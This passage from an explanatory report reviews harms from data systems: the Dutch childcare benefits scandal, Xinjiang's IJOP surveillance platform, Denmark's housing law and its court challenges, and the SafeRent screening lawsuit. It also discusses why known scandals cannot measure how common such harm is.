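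The tax authority had defended its use of nationality by saying that foreign parents must be lawfully resident to receive the allowance. The regulator replied that the authority could have checked this without storing second nationalities or scoring people by citizenship. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. In 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, partly because of a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud, often on weak evidence. Being on the list could lead officials to refuse someone a payment plan.

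### Xinjiang's police platform

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pool information on residents, who include about 12 million Uyghurs and smaller Muslim groups. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes how the platform combines identity records with data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, vehicles and home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app that feeds the platform, and the German security firm Cure53 helped reverse engineer it.

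The app prompts officers to record details such as a person's blood type, car colour and electricity use. It lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom talk to their neighbours, avoid the front door or collect money for a mosque. It also classes foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp as suspicious. When the platform flags someone, the app assigns an officer to question them and report back. Human Rights Watch found no sign of sophisticated AI in the app. The rules for deciding whom to check seemed to be simple conditions, such as whether a person drives a car registered to someone else.

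According to a leaked police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, a police big-data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what they call education and training centres and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. It found that the great majority had done nothing unlawful or violent.

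The authorities also use the platform to restrict movement. Checkpoints scan identity cards and faces, and people who have left the area where they are registered can set off an alarm and be stopped. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities confine some people to their home district and others to their homes, depending on how dangerous they consider each person. These limits have the same purpose as apartheid's pass laws, but an officer in Xinjiang can check a central record in seconds.

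The UN human rights office published an assessment in August 2022, based on official documents, leaked files and interviews with 40 people. It concluded that China had committed "serious human rights violations" and that the detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups might amount to crimes against humanity. It described the surveillance of these groups as part of a discriminatory system that treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of extremism.

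China rejected the assessment as based on "disinformation and lies". It says the centres taught job skills and countered extremism after a series of deadly attacks, and that all trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It also says that cameras in public places prevent crime and do not target any ethnic group. The attacks did happen, but they do not explain why police would investigate someone for using the back door.

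No independent court has examined the platform, and nobody outside the authorities has inspected it in use. The app shows what officers could record, and the leaked files cover only particular weeks and places. But the app, the files and the interviews come from different sources and are consistent with each other. Together they make Xinjiang the clearest documented case of one data system being used for surveillance, ethnic discrimination and restricting movement.

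### Denmark's neighbourhood lists

Denmark gives every resident a personal number, which lets the state link records of income, work, education, convictions and parents' origin. Since 2010 it has used such data to publish a yearly list of public housing estates, which it officially called "ghettos" until 2021. A 2018 law attached much heavier consequences to the list. The list covers estates with at least 1,000 residents. An estate counts as disadvantaged if it meets two of four initial criteria, which The Local gives as high unemployment, little education, high crime and low income.

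Danish law now calls a disadvantaged estate a "parallel society" if more than half of its residents are "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries". A "descendant" can be a Danish citizen who has lived in Denmark since birth. After five years in that category, the estate becomes a "transformation area", and the landlord must plan to cut public family housing to at most 40% of the estate's homes by 2030. Landlords can do this by selling, demolishing or converting flats, or by building other kinds of housing.

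Suppose two estates have the same income, crime, education and employment, but 51% of residents in the first and 49% in the second are of non-Western origin. Only the first can become a transformation area. The landlord does not choose tenants by origin when it empties a building, so a tenant of Danish origin can lose their home too. SBS's *'You cannot escape diversity'* reports that one resident, Majken Felle, lost her home under the law. Tenants have a right to another flat, but not in the same neighbourhood.

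The government says it aims to reduce segregation and help immigrants integrate. It is using linked data to break up concentrations of poor and minority residents, whereas critics of data systems usually fear that the data will create them. The number of estates in the category fell from 29 in 2018 to 12 in 2021. But this count does not measure segregation, because tenants who have to leave may move to similar estates, and an estate can also leave the category by shrinking.

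Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, left the list in December 2021 because it no longer had 1,000 residents. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) reports that the population fell below that number after a conversion, and that a housing association report shows how the estate was meant to avoid a stricter classification. Seven households challenged the termination of their leases.

Tenants in Slagelse and in Mjølnerparken, Copenhagen, brought similar cases, and the Eastern High Court (Østre Landsret) asked the EU Court of Justice whether the law amounted to ethnic discrimination. The Danish Supreme Court had paused seven of its own cases to wait for the answer (Østre Landsret, 2023).

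The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-417/23 on 18 December 2025. Its summary, *Forbud mod forskelsbehandling* (2025), reports that the court left the final decision to the Danish court, which had to determine whether the 50% criterion treats residents worse than those in similar areas below the threshold because of the ethnic origin of the majority. The EU court explained that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and culture, and that nationality or country of birth alone is not enough to establish it. A criterion that does not discriminate directly can still do so indirectly. The heading of the European Database of Asylum Law's summary, *CJEU*, correctly states that the law "may" constitute both direct and indirect discrimination.

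On 23 November 2026 the Danish Supreme Court ruled that the 2022 evictions in Helsingør were not ethnic discrimination. CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"* describes this as upholding the law. The judgment strengthens the government's position, but it concerned an estate that had already left the list, whereas Slagelse and Mjølnerparken had become transformation areas. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026), a critique of the EU judgment, points out that the court that referred those cases will make the final decision on them.

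### The SafeRent lawsuit

SafeRent Solutions, a US tenant-screening company, sold landlords a score from 200 to 800 based on applicants' eviction records and credit histories, including debts unrelated to rent. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat near Boston. A previous landlord confirmed that she had paid her rent on time for 17 years. Her score was 324, below the 443 the building required, and the management company turned her down.

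Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They argued that the score ignored the voucher, which usually pays most of the rent directly to the landlord, and so overstated the risk that a voucher holder would not pay. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers, so the plaintiffs claimed indirect discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. SafeRent replied that landlords, not the company, decided whom to accept. In 2023 the judge let the main discrimination claims go ahead, so a company supplying a score could be liable even though it owned no flats.

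The SafeRent case ended in a settlement of about $2.3 million, which the court approved in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless independent experts have checked it for fairness. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and said it settled because a trial would take time and money.

No court therefore decided whether the score discriminated, and the public never saw how well it predicted unpaid rent among voucher holders. The plaintiffs still had one convincing point, that credit card debt is a weaker predictor of unpaid rent when the government pays most of the rent. More data could have helped Louis, because a score that included the voucher and past rent payments would probably have been higher.

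### What the linked records added

Officials were looking for non-citizens on voter rolls long before DHS enlarged SAVE. In January 2019, Texas compared its rolls with driving-licence records and announced about 95,000 possible non-citizens. Within days, counties found that more than 20,000 of them were citizens, and the state soon dropped the list. In 2025, Texas used the enlarged SAVE and flagged 2,724 of its 18 million voters. The two searches used different rules, but the second list was 97% smaller, which suggests that better records spared many citizens from having to prove their citizenship. Linking records also made it easy to check every voter in more than two dozen states, including citizens by birth, whom the old system could rarely look up.

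SyRI seems to have added very little to fraud control, despite using so much data. In the childcare scandal, officials could misuse nationality data from the population register, but a harsh repayment rule did most of the financial damage. Before SafeRent existed, a landlord could order a credit report and ignore a bad one if the applicant had good references, but a fixed cut-off made this less likely.

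The Chinese government had begun its campaign against Uyghur "extremism" before the platform was widely used, and officials also chose detainees through home visits and neighbours' reports. The platform let police select thousands of people a week and recognise them at checkpoints, so it probably made the campaign faster and harder to escape. Denmark's law depends more on linked records. Without them, officials could not tell each year which estates had crossed the 50% line, though parliament still had to decide that people should lose their homes when an estate crossed it.

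### Why scandals do not give a rate

These cases became known because something had gone wrong and somebody had the means to expose it, so their number doesn't measure how common serious harm is. Suppose a country has 1,000 data systems. If 50 cause serious harm and journalists or courts expose half of those, there will be 25 scandals. There will also be 25 if 500 cause serious harm and one in twenty of those is exposed.

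The chance that harm comes to light also varies. The tenants in Denmark received written notice and could sue, while Dutch residents would usually never have heard that SyRI had analysed their files. In Xinjiang, the evidence came from leaks and from people who had left the country. A lack of known cases can therefore mean either that a system is harmless or that the people it harms can't find out or complain.

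The number of known victims within a case has a similar weakness. About 70,000 Dutch parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Some who suffered may not have applied, while the minimum payment of €30,000 gave people who had not been harmed a reason to apply. To estimate how common harm is, researchers would need a full list of systems, such as the one Dencik and colleagues tried to compile for British councils. They would then need to examine a random sample of those systems, including ones that nobody has complained about.
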